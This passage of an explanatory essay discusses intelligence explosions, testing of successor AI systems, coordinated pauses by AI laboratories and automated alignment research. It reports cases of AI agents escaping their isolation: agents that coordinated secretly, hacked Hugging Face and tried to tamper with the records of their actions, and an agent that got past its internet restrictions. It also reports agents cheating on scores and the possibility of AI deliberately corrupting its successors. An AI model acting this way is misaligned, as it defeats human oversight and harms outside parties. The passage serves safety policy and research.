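chance of success unchanged > chance of success after the change × chance that the change doesn't wreck the system

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of reaching its goal with its current design. A new design would raise that to 80% if the change worked, but there is a 40% risk that the change would ruin the system. Its overall chance with the change is then 48% (0.8 × 0.6), so it should stay as it is. If it wrongly estimates the risk at 20%, it calculates a 64% chance and makes the change. Comparing the chances therefore protects a system only if it can estimate the risk fairly well, and a weak system may be poor at this. A fixed rule, such as never altering certain parts without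 human approval, would be safer because it doesn't rely on the estimate.

Turchin also expects AI to be less cautious under pressure. An AI that people might switch off, or that rivals might overtake, would have more reason to risk a revolution, and he thinks young AI is more likely to be in this position than mature AI. In current AI research, people make these decisions, so it is companies that have to be cautious, and they face similar pressure from competitors.

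People also test each successor before they rely on it. In Turchin's account, an AI that builds its own successor has a "parent and child" problem. While the parent can still turn the child off, it has to check the child's ability, reliability and loyalty to the parent's values. It must solve the whole problem of AI safety again for every generation. Human developers can act as outside testers who don't share the parent's mistakes.

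How much this helps depends on how often the tests catch a problem. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of acquiring a serious fault in its aims. Over 50 generations, the chance of at least one fault is 39%. If tests catch nine faults in ten, the chance that at least one gets through falls to 5%. We don't know either rate for real systems, but the example shows why faster generations make good tests more important.

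Testing can easily miss rare faults. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the fault. Testers would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If customers then gave the model ten million tasks a day, it would misbehave about 1,000 times a day. Turchin adds that more complex systems need far more testing, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of parts.

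Tests can also fail because a system works against them. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AI could "poison" the development of its successors, and cite OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra for the claim that recent systems have become harder to oversee. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also raises the possibility that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later one. Deliberate corruption takes a lot of foresight, because the AI has to predict how its sabotage will affect a future model and hide the sabotage from people. The weakest self-improving systems are more likely to damage their successors by accident, and ordinary testing has a better chance of revealing accidental damage.

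### Several laboratories at once

If AI systems' aims can change faster than people can test them, an obvious response is to keep frontier systems at a moderate level of capability for a while. One laboratory can't ensure this by halting its own work, because others could still advance the frontier.

Burtsev extends his model to several laboratories by asking what happens when one of them gets slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Some of the benefit returns to the same laboratory through its own AI, and some reaches other laboratories through published results, shared software or people who change jobs. He arranges these effects in a table he calls the reproduction matrix. Each entry is the gain one laboratory receives from another, or from itself, divided by how quickly progress is getting harder for the receiving laboratory.

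Take two laboratories, A and B. Each has a feedback of 0.8 within itself and receives 0.3 from the other:

| | From A | From B |
|---|---:|---:|
| To A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| To B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Neither laboratory can amplify its own progress alone. A lead of 1 unit would shrink to 0.8 after one development cycle, 0.64 after two and 0.11 after ten. But the two laboratories can amplify their progress together. If A starts with a lead of 1 and B with none, the leads develop as follows.

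| Development cycle | Lead at A | Lead at B | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.59 |

In the second cycle, for example, A gets 0.64 from its own lead of 0.80 and 0.09 from B's lead of 0.30. The total grows by 10% every cycle. Once the two leads are equal, each laboratory keeps 80% of its own lead and gains 30% of the other's, so both leads grow by a factor of 1.1. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix and plays the same role as R does for a single laboratory. If it is above 1, small leads grow across the group as a whole. The matrix's smaller eigenvalue is 0.5, so the gap between the two laboratories halves every cycle.

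If B stops its research, A is left with only its own feedback of 0.8, and the amplification ends. With more than two laboratories, a pause by one may not be enough. Suppose ten laboratories each have an internal feedback of 0.8 and receive a total of 0.3 from the other nine. The largest eigenvalue is again 1.1, but it falls only to about 1.07 if one laboratory stops, and four have to stop before it drops below 1. If any laboratory had an internal feedback above 1, it could amplify its own progress whatever the others did.

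Secrecy has a similar effect to a pause. If A and B shared only half as much, the largest eigenvalue would be 0.95. Burtsev compares three hypothetical research environments that differ in how much participants share, how hard they work and how long improvements take to feed back.

| Environment | Research effort | Feedback delay in years | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
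| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.40 | 6.13 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 8.97 | 4.45 |

The participants in the open ecosystem put in 20% less effort than the closed laboratories but still reach AGI sooner because they share more. No participant could amplify its own progress alone. Burtsev chose all the values to illustrate the mechanism, so the table doesn't show whether real laboratories should publish more or less. Measuring a real matrix would require knowing how much one company's discoveries speed up another's research, and companies keep much of that research secret.

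Ending the amplification would also not stop frontier AI from advancing, because people would keep improving it in the ordinary way. To keep frontier systems moderately capable, laboratories would have to stop building more capable ones.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some of their work in 2026 after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped the restrictions set for them. The best known involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet, hacked into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

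In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for its latest models. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

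A longer pause may have begun in September, when an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. The pause had no set end date, and according to the Associated Press, the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

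The August pauses were short compared with the time it takes to develop a model. Two weeks is about a thirteenth of the half-year feedback delay in Burtsev's main scenarios. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted the large training run. Both companies were trying to make their work safer, not to keep AI at its present level. But the pauses show that a leading developer can stop expensive training at short notice when it has a specific reason.

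Stopping is harder for a company when its concern is the overall pace of progress, because a competitor may move ahead. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei's call and promised to match that commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

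Coordination could also take the form of rules. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists a monthly speed limit on capability gains, compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on some methods of self-improvement. A speed limit would lengthen the moderately capable stage but not make it permanent. If human level were 30 ECI points away, AI would reach it in two years at a continued pace of 15 points a year, or in five years with a limit of half a point a month.

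Such a limit would be difficult to enforce with present measurements, because the six points a year it allows are less than the uncertainty in some models' scores. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it would weaken over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, developers could train an equally capable model after four years with about 1% of the computing power. A government that wanted to keep the most advanced models from improving would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research on algorithms.

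### Learning from weaker systems

A longer stage of moderately capable AI is desirable mainly because weaker systems reveal problems while the damage is still limited. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

The Hugging Face incident suggests how long this learning takes. The attack took place in mid-July, and METR and Redwood Research published their independent investigation about six weeks later. A lab that produces a new generation of AI systems every six months can use such findings in the next one, but a lab that produced one every two weeks would have built three more by the time the findings appeared, perhaps with the same fault.

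Some defences take much longer than an investigation. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so AI might speed them up equally. A longer stage is therefore most useful where the defence depends on factories, laws or training people. But it would also delay medical advances and give criminals more time to exploit systems that were already dangerous.

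### Safety research by moderately capable AI

A longer stage would also give people more time to use moderately capable AI for safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well this works with agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

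Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Every agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The agents shared their results and built on one another's code. They weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a monitoring system checked their code for rule violations before each run.

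Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour it closed. They combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and, for each behaviour, kept one further test secret from the agents.

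The agents made progress on all ten behaviours, and their top methods also beat the untrained models on all ten secret tests. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic's summary, between 26% and 96% of the gap was closed, depending on the behaviour.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't see their results and try again, while the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The summary's comparison on deception, 85% for the agents against 20% for human researchers, is easy to misread because the 20% is an average over six proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than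 the best human one.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that human research taste added little here, though people had already made the most important choices by deciding which behaviours to reduce and how to measure them.

The agents mostly refined known methods. For reducing flattery, 98% of their proposals used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-flattering answers. The monitor also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of their work, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The monitor, like the agents, was Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed cheating that the agents didn't recognise as cheating either. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating,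 because this model's reasoning still tends to reveal its attempts, but warns that future models may be different.

A further experiment bears on whether a weaker AI can pass on good aims to a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5's best method closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released, and needed only about 2,400 training examples. This is encouraging for the idea of having each generation of AI align the next. But the comparison covers only the ten behaviours that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, while Anthropic's training has to address many others.

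Some failures also go unmeasured because they are too rare or too new for anyone to have built a test. A method may have damaged abilities that nobody checked, and Anthropic didn't examine whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because they are comparatively safe to automate. An AI's mistakes could go unnoticed in research that people can't easily check.

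The agents finished each problem within two days, so much of this work could fit into a stage of only a few months. A stage lasting years would help more with problems that don't yet have good tests, such as finding out whether a model hides its aims. People would have to invent those tests first, and moderately capable AI may be least useful for that.

### What Chan and colleagues ask of governments

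In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues conclude that AI may soon be able to do most AI research and that this could set off an intelligence explosion. The 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They say the productivity gains from AI haven't yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion but are probably approaching it.

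The main calculation assumes that AI research is already fully automated. If the returns to research stayed at the average of past estimates and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. In two of the three research fields behind that average, the uncertainty range includes returns too low for any acceleration. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data.

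The authors also think AI could become superhuman in narrow areas long before it does so generally. This might give society more time to respond, although AI research could be one of those areas.

They first ask governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Companies would report how much of their research is done by AI, and the figures on algorithmic progress and spending that outsiders need to estimate the loop gain. Governments could also have independent experts evaluate AI systems before companies use them internally, or place auditors inside the companies, as the United States does with inspectors at nuclear plants. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover AI that a company uses only for its own research or don't specify what the company has to report.

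Other proposals would prepare society for rapid change through emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control over AI, better medical defences against biological attacks, and safeguards on how governments use AI. These can take years to set up, so their proponents want work to begin before anyone knows whether an explosion will happen.

The proposals that would directly affect how long the moderately capable stage lasts concern the pace of automated research. Governments could allow development to continue only with adequate safety measures, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They could also prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres and to verify international agreements. The paper doesn't recommend a particular speed limit or call for an immediate halt. It warns that delay has drawbacks, and that a government with these powers could abuse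 them by slowing every company except the one it favoured.
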